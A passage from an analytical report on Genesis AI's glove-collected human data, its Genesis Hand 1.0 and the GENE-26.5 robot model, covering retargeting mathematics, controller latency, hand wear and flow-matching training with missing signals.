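$$R = \frac{T_{\text{teleoperation}}(s)}{T_{\text{glove}}(s)}$$

where *T*(*s*) is the number of paid hours that it takes to bring the robot to a success rate *s*. Those hours should include setup, calibration, resets and discarded attempts. For the glove, they should also include any time that operators spend collecting robot data. If teleoperation takes 50 hours to reach 80% success, and the glove takes 8 hours plus 2 hours of teleoperation, *R* is 5. If the glove takes 20 hours plus 5, *R* is only 2, even if each glove recording was just as quick to make.

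A fair test would keep the tasks, objects, robot and amount of training the same, and give both groups of collectors equal practice. The testers would choose the tasks in advance and report all the results, including those where the glove did worse. The people judging the robot shouldn't know which data it was trained on. Both versions should start from the same pre-trained model, ideally one that wasn't trained on recordings of the test tasks. Otherwise, results attributed to the glove could be partly due to hours of earlier data that the test didn't count.

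The answer would considerably affect the cost of each demonstration. In the earlier example, gloves roughly halved the cost of an hour of recording. If they also produced five times as many useful demonstrations per hour, each one would cost about an eleventh as much. But if Genesis AI's "efficiency" figure already includes the cost of the equipment, multiplying the two figures would count part of the saving twice.

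### Other large collections

Genesis AI's total is large, but other companies report more hours.

| Collection | Hours | What the hours contain |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis AI, May 2026 | Over 200,000 | Glove data, egocentric video and third-person video in unknown proportions |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Gripper movements and camera images |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 1,000,000 | Egocentric video |
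| Robot datasets converted by Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 10,207 | Robot observations and actions, some of them simulated |

Generalist AI gathers its data with what it calls "data hands". Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes them as wearable pincers that capture small movements and images while people do manual work. According to Li, the company had more than 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was adding about 10,000 a week. That pace is consistent with the half a million hours it announced five months later. Li reported no newer total when the company released its next model in August 2026. At the same pace, the collection would have reached about 700,000 hours by then.

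Generalist AI's hours are easier to interpret than Genesis AI's because they all come from similar devices that record how the gripper moved. If gloves supplied 10% of Genesis AI's data, Generalist AI had 25 times as many hours of directly recorded hand or gripper movements; if they supplied 50%, it had five times as many. But gripper data doesn't contain the separate finger movements needed for a job such as pipetting, so a much smaller glove collection could be more useful to a company building a five-fingered hand.

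Dyna Robotics, another American robot company, pre-trained its Dyna-2 model on a million hours of egocentric video. Maxinsights claims to have been the largest supplier of that video too. It also claims to have delivered over two million hours in total, but it now has about 1.5 million in stock, so it may have sold some recordings to more than one customer. If so, Genesis AI's and Dyna's collections may overlap, and adding their totals would overstate how much human work has been recorded.

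Robot data is far scarcer, largely for practical reasons. The datasets that Ye and colleagues converted hold about as many hours as Generalist AI gathers in a week. If a teleoperated robot produced three hours of data a day on 250 days a year, a company would need about 270 robots to collect 200,000 hours in a year. But hour for hour, data collected on a robot is the most directly useful kind for that same robot, so the gap in value is smaller than the gap in hours.

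There is no agreed standard for which hours of data to count. According to the Huxiu account, the world had about 500,000 hours of high-quality data on physical interaction in early 2026, and a general household robot would need 10 million or more. Generalist AI alone claimed to have 500,000 hours by April, and Maxinsights claims several times as much. The 500,000-hour estimate makes sense only if "high-quality" excludes much of the data these companies advertise, and by that standard much of Genesis AI's 200,000 hours might not qualify either.

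## How does a recorded hand movement become a robot hand movement?

Engineers normally use a calculation called retargeting to turn a glove recording into commands for a robot's motors. Genesis AI wants to make most of that calculation unnecessary by building a robot hand with the same size and joints as a human hand.

### Ordinary retargeting

Retargeting software usually concentrates on the fingertips, because they do most of the touching. Let *xᵢ* be the recorded position of the person's fingertip *i*, measured from the wrist, and let *q* be the list of the robot's joint angles. The software knows the lengths of the robot's finger segments, so it can compute *fᵢ*(*q*), the place where those angles would put the robot's own fingertip. For every time step it searches for the angles that minimise

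$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \lVert f_i(q) - x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert q - q_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

while keeping every joint within its range. The weights *wᵢ* set how much each finger counts, and an engineer might give the thumb and index finger more weight than the others. The term with *λ* penalises large changes from the previous step's angles, *q*ₚᵣₑᵥ. A finger with three bending joints can reach the same point in many postures, and without this penalty it could jump from one posture to another between steps.

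Copying the person's joint angles would be much simpler. A finger with only two joints is enough to show why this fails. If its segments have lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂, and the joints bend by *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, the fingertip is at

$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

where *x* is the distance forward from the knuckle and *y* the distance down. Suppose the person's segments are 45 and 35 millimetres long and the joints bend by 30 and 40 degrees. The fingertip is then 50.9 millimetres forward and 55.4 millimetres down. A robot finger with segments 10% longer, at the same angles, puts its tip 56.0 millimetres forward and 60.9 down, which is 7.5 millimetres from where it should be. The error is always a tenth of the distance from knuckle to fingertip, so it reaches 8 millimetres when the finger is straight and shrinks as the finger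 curls.

Retargeting can remove this error by bending the robot's joints differently. With the knuckle at 20.3 degrees and the other joint at 63.0, the longer finger's tip is in exactly the right place. However, its last segment now points 83 degrees downward, compared with 70 for the person's, so the pad of the finger meets the object at an angle that is 13 degrees off. That hardly matters for pressing a button, but it could matter for screwing a one-centimetre cap onto a tube, which is one of the tasks in Genesis AI's laboratory video.

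The effect on a grasp depends on the object. If the whole robot hand is 10% larger than the person's, copying the joint angles makes every distance between fingertips 10% larger too. When the person's thumb and index finger meet, the robot's also meet, so the robot can still pinch a sheet of paper. But when the person holds a 60-millimetre tomato, the robot's fingertips would be 66 millimetres apart and wouldn't touch it. If the robot's fingers are longer but its thumb isn't, its thumb and index finger don't meet even when the person's do.

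The formula also has no term for the object. A fingertip 2 millimetres outside an eggshell gets the same score as one 2 millimetres inside it, although the robot would drop the egg in the first case and crush it in the second. Engineers can add terms for contact, but then the software needs the object's shape and position, which a glove doesn't measure. Computing time matters little for training data, because the software can process recordings overnight. Consistent errors are more serious. If the software always misplaces the thumb in the same direction, collecting more recordings doesn't average out the error.

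### The 1:1:1 mapping

If the robot's finger segments and joints were identical to the person's, copying the recorded angles would put every fingertip in the right place and at the right tilt, so those angles would be the solution to the minimisation. This is the reasoning behind the "1:1:1 mapping" between glove, human hand and robot hand. Genesis AI writes in its technical post that the design maps human motions directly to the robot hand, "effectively eliminating the need for complex retargeting algorithms", with "near-lossless information transfer". Gervet put the condition more strictly in remarks published by the radio station KLIN, saying that recorded movements "won't translate well" unless the robot's hand exactly matches a human hand, and that the company has solved the problem by building one that does.

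The glove helps map touch as well as movement. According to the technical post, the human and the robot hand can share the glove's sensing interface, which keeps the data consistent between training and use. A pressure sensor on the tip of a worker's index finger would match one in the same place on the robot, and the model could process both the same way. Sharing the outer material would also give the robot about the same friction on an egg or a pipette as the worker had. The post doesn't make clear whether the robot wears a glove or has the same kind of skin built in.

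The glove and the robot hand probably share only the touch layer. A robot can measure its joint angles directly, so it doesn't need magnetic finger tracking, and the steel and magnets in its motors would disturb the magnetic field.

The mapping also stops at the wrist. Robot arms rarely have human proportions, so software must calculate which joint angles bring the robot's wrist to the recorded position beside the object. Industrial robots have done this calculation for decades, but it can fail when the recorded position is out of reach, or when copying a person's two-handed movement would require the robot's arms to pass through each other.

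### Genesis Hand 1.0

The robot hand in this plan is Genesis Hand 1.0. Genesis AI says it is the same size as a human hand, with soft material across the palm and fingers meant to give under pressure like skin. It has 20 active degrees of freedom, meaning 20 movements that the hand drives with its own motors. The company's description doesn't include dimensions, weight or grip force.

The hand is "direct-drive", so its motors turn the joints without gearboxes in between. It is also "back-drivable", which means that someone who pushes on a finger can turn the motor behind it. The two properties are related. With a gear ratio of *n*, a push on the finger has to overcome the motor's inertia multiplied by *n*²:

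$$J_{\text{felt}} = n^2 J_{\text{motor}}$$

A gear ratio of 100 to 1 makes the motor 10,000 times as heavy to turn from the finger's side, so the finger is almost rigid. Without gears, the finger gives way when it bumps into a table, and the motor's current is a fair measure of how hard the finger is pressing, because gear friction doesn't distort it.

Direct drive limits how hard a finger can press. Pressing with 10 newtons at the end of an 80-millimetre finger takes 0.8 newton-metres of torque at the knuckle. A motor with a 10-to-1 gearbox would need to supply only about a tenth of that, but a direct-drive motor has to supply all of it and still be small enough to fit. It also heats up during a steady grip, even though nothing is moving. Marchandon and Sterling reported in November that Genesis AI designs its own motors, gearboxes and hands. The gearboxes may be for the arms or the base,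 so this doesn't show that the company has given up direct drive in the fingers.

Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand* mentions "20 internal motors", which suggests that the motors sit in the fingers and palm. Genesis AI's own description doesn't give their location. The robot maker 1X Technologies instead put the hand motors of its humanoid Neo in the forearm, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. Most of the muscles that bend human fingers are also in the forearm and pull on tendons. Forearm motors can be bigger and stronger, and they keep weight out of the fingers. But artificial tendons stretch and rub, so the fingertip doesn't follow the motor exactly. Motors close to the joints are therefore a sensible choice for a company that wants to pass recorded angles straight to the joints.

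Twenty degrees of freedom are not unusual for a research hand. The paper *RAPID Hand* describes a compact, inexpensive hand with the same number, plus touch sensors in the fingertips and a camera at the wrist. Its designers also developed the hand and the data-collection interface together, but they collect data by teleoperation. Genesis AI's approach differs mainly in the exact size match and in the plan to record people who never operate the robot.

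### How much gets lost?

Adult hands range from about 165 to 210 millimetres long, measured from the wrist to the tip of the middle finger, so a "human-sized" robot hand of fixed size can match only some of them. The table assumes a robot hand 190 millimetres long with an 80-millimetre index finger, and wearers whose fingers are in proportion to their hands. The last column shows what happens when the robot copies the angles of an outstretched finger.

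| Wearer's hand | Wearer's index finger | Robot's fingertip |
|---|---|---|
| 165 mm | 69.5 mm | 10.5 mm too far out |
| 180 mm | 75.8 mm | 4.2 mm too far out |
| 190 mm | 80.0 mm | In the right place |
| 210 mm | 88.4 mm | 8.4 mm short |

These errors are about as large as the fingertip errors that Meta's researchers measured for their own gloves, and they add to any error from Genesis AI's glove. The mapping is therefore one-to-one only for people whose hands match the robot's. For everyone else, the company needs some retargeting, even if it is simpler than usual. It could also choose wearers whose hands match, though this would reduce variety, build the robot hand in several sizes, or give the model each wearer's measurements and let it learn the adjustment.

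The number of joints is a smaller problem. A common count gives each of the four fingers four degrees of freedom and the thumb five, which makes 21 without the wrist. The hand model for Peiffer and colleagues' fibre-optic glove has 20. These counts leave out the palm, which people fold slightly when they cup a handful of rice or close the hand around a screwdriver. A robot with a stiff palm would have to reach further with its ring and little fingers for the same grip. But people can't move all their joints independently. Most can't bend the last joint of a finger without also bending the one before it, so a recording contains fewer independent movements than the 20 or 21 counted.

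The thumb's geometry is especially important because the thumb takes part in nearly every grasp. The two main axes at its base are not perpendicular, sit in different places, and vary from person to person. If a 60-millimetre robot thumb is the right length but its base points 5 degrees the wrong way, the tip ends up about 5 millimetres off.

Force causes a loss that even a perfect copy of the hand wouldn't prevent. When someone holds a glass, the glove records where the fingers stopped, which is at the surface of the glass. A robot that moves its fingers to exactly that position touches the glass without squeezing it. To produce a force, the controller has to aim at a point inside the object and let the finger push against the surface like a spring:

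$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

With a stiffness *K* of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, a grip of 4 newtons requires a target 8 millimetres inside the glass. Teleoperation recordings often contain such targets, because the operator keeps closing the controls after the robot's fingers have made contact. Glove recordings don't, so the software or the model has to infer the targets from the touch data. The transfer therefore depends on the pressure sensors, and a poorly calibrated sensor leads to a wrong grip even when every joint angle is right.

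The robot also can't produce some of the forces that a human hand can. An adult can squeeze with several hundred newtons. If a mechanic wearing the glove loosens a tight bolt, the recording may show a grip that small direct-drive motors can't produce. *WHED* raised this objection about movements that a robot can't copy, and it also applies to strength. The egg, the straw and the pipette in the company's videos mostly need a light touch.

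The softness of a fingertip changes how its force acts on an object. If a soft fingertip spreads 4 newtons over 100 square millimetres, the average pressure is 40 kilopascals. A harder fingertip that applies the same force over 50 square millimetres produces 80 kilopascals, so the same sensor gives a different reading for the same grip. A larger contact patch also resists twisting better, which helps when two fingers hold a knife by the end of its handle. The soft covering on Genesis Hand 1.0 should reduce these differences, but the company has published no comparison of it with human skin.

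Genesis AI could test whether the transfer is "near-lossless" by recording people with small, medium and large hands, replaying their movements on the robot without camera-based correction, and measuring how much its fingertip movements and grip forces differ from the originals. The company's May announcement includes no such test.

### Which hand is in the videos?

The May videos can't fill that gap, because the robot in them very probably had a different hand from Genesis Hand 1.0. Genesis AI ends the technical post's passage on that hand by saying that the model "currently runs on" an earlier platform, so the platform must include at least the robot's hand. According to the post, the robot did all the tasks, from cooking to piano playing, on the same hardware platform.

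Genesis AI's press release doesn't identify the hand in the video, and a reader would probably assume it is the company's own. The release introduces the model and the hand together, describes "proprietary hardware that exactly matches the human hand", and presents the video as proof of what the model can do. News reports often assumed the hand was Genesis AI's. The newsletter The Rundown Robotics wrote that "Genesis' robotic hands" crack the eggs and play the piano. The Robot Report quoted Zhou's statement that the company was presenting the industry's most advanced brain and hand "today", which is accurate but could lead readers to the same conclusion.

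The company's technical post, press release and later pages on Eno do not give the make or model of the hand in the videos. According to the post, the arms came from an unnamed outside supplier. The hands may have come from a supplier too, or they may have been an earlier design of the company's own. A reader who knew the model could look up its size, joints and strength and compare them with those of a human hand.

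The videos show the older hand, so they don't test the 1:1:1 mapping and are weaker evidence for it. They also count against the strict version of the company's argument, that recordings of people translate badly to any hand that isn't an exact match. If that were so, the robot in the video shouldn't have gained much from the recordings. Either human data is useful across a wider range of hands than Gervet's remark implies, or the short sessions of robot data for each task contributed more than the emphasis on human recordings suggests, or possibly both.

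By June, Genesis AI was presenting its in-house hand as part of a complete robot. *Meet Eno* describes arms fitted with proprietary hands that "exactly match the form and function of human hands". An undated Genesis AI product page lists the same 20 back-drivable degrees of freedom and one-to-one size match as Genesis Hand 1.0, and names GENE-26.5 as the model that drives the robot. The company has therefore had both the old and new hands and one model to run on them, but it has not published a comparison of the two hands on the same tasks with the same training data. Such a comparison would show directly how much the closer match helps.

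### Why human data needs precise control

The right joint angles are useful only if the robot reaches them on time. The model outputs a movement, a controller turns it into frequent small targets, and the electronics at each motor adjust the current to reach them. Each layer of software between the model and the motors adds some delay and error.

A model can learn to compensate for these faults from teleoperation data, but human recordings don't contain them. If the model learns from a recording that the hand should be above the bowl at a certain moment, a robot that lags won't be there yet and will release the egg too early. Genesis AI considered adding artificial delays during training, but it argues that the real delays are hard to imitate because they change with the arm's posture, speed and load, and with whatever it is touching. The company therefore replaced the supplier's controller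 on the robot's two arms with its own.

The new controller updates its targets 500 times a second, or once every 2 milliseconds. It can use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring with an adjustable stiffness, much like the finger pressing on the glass. The company published two comparisons with the supplier's default controller:

| Test | Supplier's controller | Genesis AI's controller |
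|---|---|---|
| Average error while tracing a circle 15 cm across in 4 seconds | About 20 mm | About 2 mm |
| Delay while one joint swings back and forth | About 80 ms | 9 ms, or about 3 ms after tuning |

A delay matters more the faster the hand moves. If the hand travels at speed *v* and the controller is late by a time *τ*, the hand is behind its intended position by

$$e = v\,\tau$$

A careful placing movement might have a speed of 0.1 metres per second, an ordinary reach 0.5 and a quick one 1.

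| Hand speed | Lag at 80 ms | Lag at 9 ms | Lag at 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 8 mm | 0.9 mm | 0.3 mm |
| 0.5 m/s | 40 mm | 4.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| 1 m/s | 80 mm | 9 mm | 3 mm |

The new controller keeps careful movements, but not fast ones, well within the few millimetres of error that Genesis AI considers decisive. The old controller would have missed by more than that even on a careful movement.

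The same formula can be applied to the circle test. The path is 471 millimetres long, so the arm moves at about 118 millimetres per second. At that speed, a delay of 80 milliseconds produces 9.4 millimetres of lag, less than half of the supplier's 20-millimetre error. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as friction or a spring setting that was too soft to hold the arm on its path. The new controller's delay of 9 milliseconds accounts for about 1 millimetre of its 2-millimetre error. This breakdown is rough, because the company measured the delay in a separate test on a single joint. It also assumes that the company measured the error from the moving target. If it measured from the nearest point on the circle, an arm could lag behind the target while staying on the circle, and delay would explain almost none of the error.

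These are large improvements, and the company describes the speed and size of the movement in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt the circle test. The old controller may be a weak baseline, because suppliers often ship arms with cautious settings and expert tuning might have improved it considerably. The fairest comparison of delay would be between two tuned controllers, but the company reports a tuned result only for its own.

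A constant delay is also easier to fix than the table suggests. If the arm is always 80 milliseconds late, the software can send each planned command 80 milliseconds early. Genesis AI's point about changing loads is a fair objection, but a stronger one is that the software can't send reactions early. When an egg begins to slip, the robot can respond only after its sensors detect the slip. The controller's 3 milliseconds are then only part of the delay. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can add as much as 33 milliseconds, and the model needs time to compute. Genesis AI has published no figure for the total delay from camera or touch sensor to movement. *RAPID Hand* reports a delay of less than 7 milliseconds for its sensors alone.

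The measurements cover the arms but not the fingers, which receive most of the glove's information. The closest thing to a finger test is the piano performance, which the company staged to show its control system's speed and accuracy. A separate model, trained in simulation, played the piano, and the company hasn't published the timing errors or wrong notes.

Still, the arm is probably no longer the largest source of error. Suppose the glove has a fingertip error of 7.2 millimetres, like Meta's fibre-optic glove, and the difference in size between the wearer's 180-millimetre hand and the robot's adds 4.2. If the errors are unrelated, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With the supplier's arm controller, which has an error of 20 millimetres, the total is 21.7 millimetres. With an arm error of 2 millimetres, the total falls to 8.6, nearly all of it from the glove and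 the difference in hand size, so an even better controller would barely reduce it. A robot with cameras can correct part of the remaining error as it moves, as long as its fingers are in view.

### Hands that wear out within weeks

The robot hand has to keep matching a human hand as it wears. Rob (2026), in *Genesis AI взяла $500 млн при оценке $3,5 млрд*, reports that Zhou has admitted the hands wear out after a few weeks of ordinary work. Rob is an AI agent that writes for the Russian-language site Eclibra, so the article alone would be weak evidence. But Rob attributes the admission to a TechCrunch report of 17 November 2026, the day Genesis AI announced its $500 million round, and Dina uses the same report for the number of people wearing the gloves. The admission is also more believable because it runs against the company's interest, although the second-hand account doesn't specify how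 heavily the robots were working.

If "a few weeks" means four weeks of 40 hours, a pair of hands lasts 160 working hours and each robot needs 13 pairs a year. Rob puts the number of Eno robots at 30 to 40, all in pilot projects. A fleet of 35 would need 910 hands a year, which would be inconvenient but feasible for a well-funded company. The cost per hour matters more to customers. At a hypothetical $2,000 per replacement pair, the hands alone would add $12.50 to every hour of work, half the $25 wage in the earlier cost example.

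Wear also makes the mapping less accurate before the hand fails. One degree of looseness in a knuckle moves the tip of an 80-millimetre finger by 1.4 millimetres. As the soft covering thins, the fingertip gets harder and its friction changes, and sensors in or under the covering may give different readings for the same grip. The model would then control a hand that no longer matches the one in its training data, unless the company recalibrates the hand or keeps collecting data as it ages.

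Zhou told Reuters that some of the new money will go toward improving how the robot handles objects, and that he expects a wider rollout in 2027 (Marchandon and Sterling). Whether the hands can be ready by then depends partly on which component fails. A direct-drive joint has no gears to wear out, so the likely points of failure are the covering, the wiring and the bearings. A customer could replace a worn covering in minutes if it came off like a glove, but worn bearings or broken wires inside 20 small joints would mean replacing the whole hand.

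## How does GENE-26.5 learn from gloves, video and robots together?

Most of Genesis AI's training data lacks robot commands, and much of it also lacks touch. If the company discarded every recording that lacked a signal, it would lose nearly everything it has collected. It instead trains one model on all the sources, and each recording teaches the model only about the signals it contains. In its technical post, Genesis AI lists these signals:

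| Source | Vision | Language | Hand position | Touch | Robot commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Glove data | Yes | Yes | Yes, "refined" | Yes | Not listed |
| Robot data | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Internet text and video | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The row for robot data is surely incomplete, because a robot that works from camera images must have trained on some, and its motors report their positions. It is less certain that the robot data includes touch. In egocentric video, software has to estimate the hand's position from the images, which is probably why the post calls the glove's version "refined". Language means text that goes with a recording, such as "crack the egg". For the Rubik's Cube, an outside program works out the moves and the model receives them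 as language instructions.

### One distribution for all the signals

The squared-error formula for imitation learning works poorly when people do the same job in different ways. If half of them reach around a glass on the left and half on the right, the path with the lowest average error goes straight ahead, into the glass. A model that learns a probability distribution can assign high probability to both routes and low probability to the middle one.

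Genesis AI applies this idea to every signal at once. If *v* stands for the images, *l* for language, *h* for hand positions, *c* for touch and *a* for robot commands, the model learns the joint distribution

$$p(v, l, h, c, a)$$

which is high for combinations that occur together in real work. A thumb on a pipette's plunger goes with pressure at the thumb's tip, but a thumb in mid-air doesn't. Apart from the instruction, each letter stands for a sequence over a stretch of time, which the company calls a trajectory. The distribution therefore also covers timing, such as pressure rising just after the thumb arrives.

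### Flow matching

Nobody can write this distribution down directly, so the model learns a procedure for drawing samples from it. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced the procedure and tested it on images. The training software takes a real recording *x*₁ and an equally long list of random numbers *x*₀, and blends them:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

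The software picks *τ* at random between 0, which gives pure noise, and 1, which gives the recording. (*τ* isn't the time within the recording, because the blend covers the whole sequence.) A neural network then sees the blend and predicts the direction from the noise to the recording. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, y) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

where *v*_θ is the network's prediction, *θ* its adjustable numbers, and *y* anything it sees without noise, such as the instruction. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of *τ*. *TacForcing* (2026), a paper on robot control with touch, uses this standard form. Genesis AI hasn't published its own version, which may differ in detail.

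For example, if a scaled knuckle angle is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the blend at *τ* = 0.25 is −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at that rate for the remaining 0.75 gives 0.8, the recorded angle.

The software produces something new by starting from fresh noise and taking small steps in the predicted direction until *τ* reaches 1. Each step requires another run of the network, so the robot has to wait longer to move if there are more steps. Genesis AI hasn't disclosed how many steps it uses. Lipman and colleagues found that their straight paths allow faster generation than the curved paths of diffusion models, an older family of models that also turn noise into data.

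Many recordings could have produced the same blend, so the network learns the average direction over all of them. Lipman and colleagues proved that following these directions still reproduces the whole distribution, unlike the averaging that sent the hand into the glass. In the glass example, let −1 be the left route and +1 the right. At *τ* = 0, the blend is pure noise and the average destination is 0. At *τ* = 0.5, a blend of 0.3 more likely came from the right route, so the average destination is 0.54. At *τ* = 0.8, the same blend almost certainly came from the right route, and the average is 1.00. Each sample therefore ends up on one side as the noise disappears.

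### Training on a glove recording

A two-second glove recording of someone pressing a pipette's plunger would have 60 time steps at 30 steps a second. If the glove measures 20 finger angles and 50 points of pressure, the recording would hold 1,200 finger values and 3,000 touch values, plus the images and the instruction. A robot with seven arm joints and 20 finger joints would need 27 commands per step, so the recording would leave 1,620 command slots empty.

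Genesis AI writes only that the model infers missing signals "through denoising". Two published methods show how this can work. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified World Models*, fill the empty places with pure noise and set the noise level for that signal to its maximum, so the network can tell that they contain no information. *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a model called TTP, whose training leaves unavailable values out of the loss. Together, the two methods would process the pipette recording like this:

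1. The software blends the finger, touch and image values with noise.
2. It fills the 1,620 command places with noise alone.
3. The network predicts a direction for every value.
4. The software scores the finger, touch and image predictions, ignores the command predictions, and adjusts the network.

The loss then becomes a sum over the signals *k*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k m_k\,\lambda_k\,\lVert v_k - (x_{1,k} - x_{0,k}) \rVert^2$$

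Here *mₖ* is 1 if the recording contains the signal and 0 if it doesn't, and *λₖ* is the weight the developers give that signal. This recording contains no robot commands, so *m* is 0 for them and the recording provides no direct training on motors. The model can still learn from it how the thumb's pressure follows its movement, and what both look like on camera.

The software also has to distinguish a missing reading from a reading of zero. A glove reading of zero pressure is useful because it shows that the hand isn't touching anything. If the software entered zeros for the touch data that internet video lacks, the model would learn that people lift frying pans without pressing on them. *VeriTouch* (2026), which trains a model to predict video and touch together, therefore keeps real zeros in the training data and masks the sensors that a sample lacks.

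### Different questions for the same model

A model that has learned how the signals fit together can take some of them as given and fill in the others. Genesis AI calls these "conditional queries" and lists seven uses: control, generative simulation, state estimation, inverse dynamics, goal inference, rendering and value estimation. The post doesn't define the inputs and outputs, but the usual meanings of the terms suggest the following for five of them:

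| Use | Given | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Current images, joint positions and instruction | The next robot commands |
| State estimation | Images | Hand position and touch |
| Inverse dynamics | Images before and after a movement | The commands that caused it |
| Generative simulation | Current images and planned commands | Future images and touch |
| Goal inference | Images of work in progress | The intended result |

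Zhu and colleagues switch between such uses by giving each signal its own noise level. A known signal has no noise, and a signal to be ignored stays at full noise. The software then removes noise, step by step, only from the signal it is predicting. For control, it predicts the commands and leaves the future images as noise. For inverse dynamics, it predicts the commands from known future images.

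In simulation, Zhu and colleagues gave their model the future images from recorded demonstrations and had it infer the commands. Within the length of the original recording, it completed one task in 65% of attempts and another in 55%. In control mode, without the future images, it completed them in 47% and 26% of attempts within the same limit, but it nearly always succeeded when it had more time.

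Their experiment with missing commands is closer to what Genesis AI needs. They trained the model on 2,000 recordings from real robots, then trained it again with 2,000 more added, whose commands they had deleted. After fine-tuning, average success on five real tasks under familiar conditions rose from 76% to 83%. For GR1, an earlier model that marks missing commands with a learned placeholder, the extra video lowered the average from 60% to 55%. Recordings without commands can therefore help or hurt, depending on the model. The added video showed the same type of robot arm, so this was an easier test than learning from human hands.

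Filling in missing signals also has a limit that no training method removes. If half of all glove recordings show a firm grip, and half of all robot recordings contain a command to close the hand tightly, that doesn't establish that the command causes the firm grip. The model can connect them only through signals that both sources contain, such as images and hand positions. Robot recordings with touch would supply the connection directly, but Genesis AI hasn't disclosed whether it has any. The sources need enough in common even though the post says that training works "without requiring explicit alignment", which probably means that nobody has to pair each glove recording with a matching robot recording.

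### Knowledge from existing models

Existing models can supply some of what GENE-26.5 would otherwise have to learn from Genesis AI's own recordings. Vision-language models, trained on images and text, can already recognise a centrifuge and interpret an instruction to seal a tube. Video-prediction models, which the company calls world models, generate video of what happens after a given action, such as an egg falling when a hand opens. According to Genesis AI, vision-language models supply "intent and semantic representations", world models supply physical dynamics, and the company's joint distribution "can leverage both". That wording leaves open whether GENE-26.5 includes either kind of model.

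*π0* (2024) presents a well-documented way to reuse a vision-language model, with a robot model built on one called PaliGemma. The software converts camera images into the same internal form as words. A separate set of weights, the "action expert", then generates the robot's movements by flow matching. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a later version in which the action expert's training doesn't change the rest of the model, which presumably protects what the rest had learned from images and text.

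Other developers start from a video model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes VideoVLA, which converts a pre-trained video generator into a model that produces future video and actions together. This design is closer to Genesis AI's description of a joint distribution, though a model built on a vision-language model could also fit that description. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) reports that training a model to predict video from known actions substantially improved its action predictions, and that learning to generate actions improved its video predictions.

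### Human data first, then robot data

Genesis AI describes three stages: pre-training on varied human demonstrations, "aligning with a small amount of robot data", and continuous improvement through feedback from the real world and simulation.

TTP follows a similar order, and its results suggest that touch data from people can help a robot. The researchers pre-trained it on 160 hours of touch and movement data, then trained it further on robot tasks. Pre-training raised the average score from 50% to 79% on two delicate tasks, moving potato chips and folding paper. The robot hands in those tasks had only six degrees of freedom, so the benefit didn't depend on closely copying the human hand. However, each task had just 15 trials, and plugging in a connector still succeeded in only 10 to 20% of trials. About 37 of the 160 hours came from people wearing touch gloves. For most of the rest, software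 computed the contacts from the shapes and positions of hands and objects.

It isn't clear what Genesis AI means by "aligning". It could mean one stage that prepares the model for robots in general, or just the fine-tuning for each skill, which took under an hour of robot data for most of the hard skills. NVIDIA's EgoScale has both stages, and its general stage uses about four hours of robot data, according to *Physical AI* (2026). If GENE-26.5 also had a general stage, the company's per-skill figures leave out robot data that every skill relied on.

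In simulation tests, GENE-26.5 controlled a simulated robot without training on any simulated data or any data for the particular tasks. It must either have learned to control robots from recordings of real ones, or have predicted hand movements that other software converted into robot commands.

The feedback stage was still largely a plan in May. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026) describes how the company runs its models in simulation, looks at where they fail, and uses the failures to decide what data to collect. This is a more limited use than the "self-evolving cycle where AI trains the AI" described in its press release three weeks earlier. The company plans to add reinforcement learning, in which the model would attempt tasks in simulation and train on the scores. It also did not yet have feedback from customers. In the June talk, Genesis AI presented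 bringing the robot to market as the way to get data from deployments and train a better model.

### What robot data adds

Robot recordings can include the motor commands, which differ from the measured joint positions whenever the hand grips something. *DexPort* (2026) recorded both, using a portable device that carries the same robot hand that later does the task. Training on the commands instead of the positions raised the average success rate from 11% to 64% across three tasks. Because the hand was identical in collection and use, this result suggests that even a perfect copy of the human hand would still need robot data. Genesis AI's touch data could make up for some of the missing commands, but the model still has to learn how a particular robot's motors turn commands into pressure.

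*Hand2Robot* (2026) shows how the two kinds of data work together. The table gives average success on three tasks, such as inserting toast.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Human demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 0 | 48.3% |
| 20 | 50 | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 80.0% |
| 40 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 60 | 0 | 81.7% |

The 100 human demonstrations helped about as much as 40 robot demonstrations, but only when the model also had 20 from the robot. In *DexRoam* (2026), human demonstrations alone produced no successes, but combining them with 25 robot demonstrations worked at least as well as using 50 robot demonstrations alone. *DexRoam* concludes that human data "amplifies rather than replaces" robot data. These results support Genesis AI's use of a small robot dataset after pre-training, but they make eliminating robot data entirely look much harder.

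### Undisclosed choices

Genesis AI hasn't published the architecture of GENE-26.5 or its parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. The company's simulation post compares three models called only Small, Medium and Large. By contrast, *π*0.6* names its base model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and gives the action expert's size as 860 million parameters. Without such figures for GENE-26.5, outsiders can't estimate how powerful a computer the robot needs.

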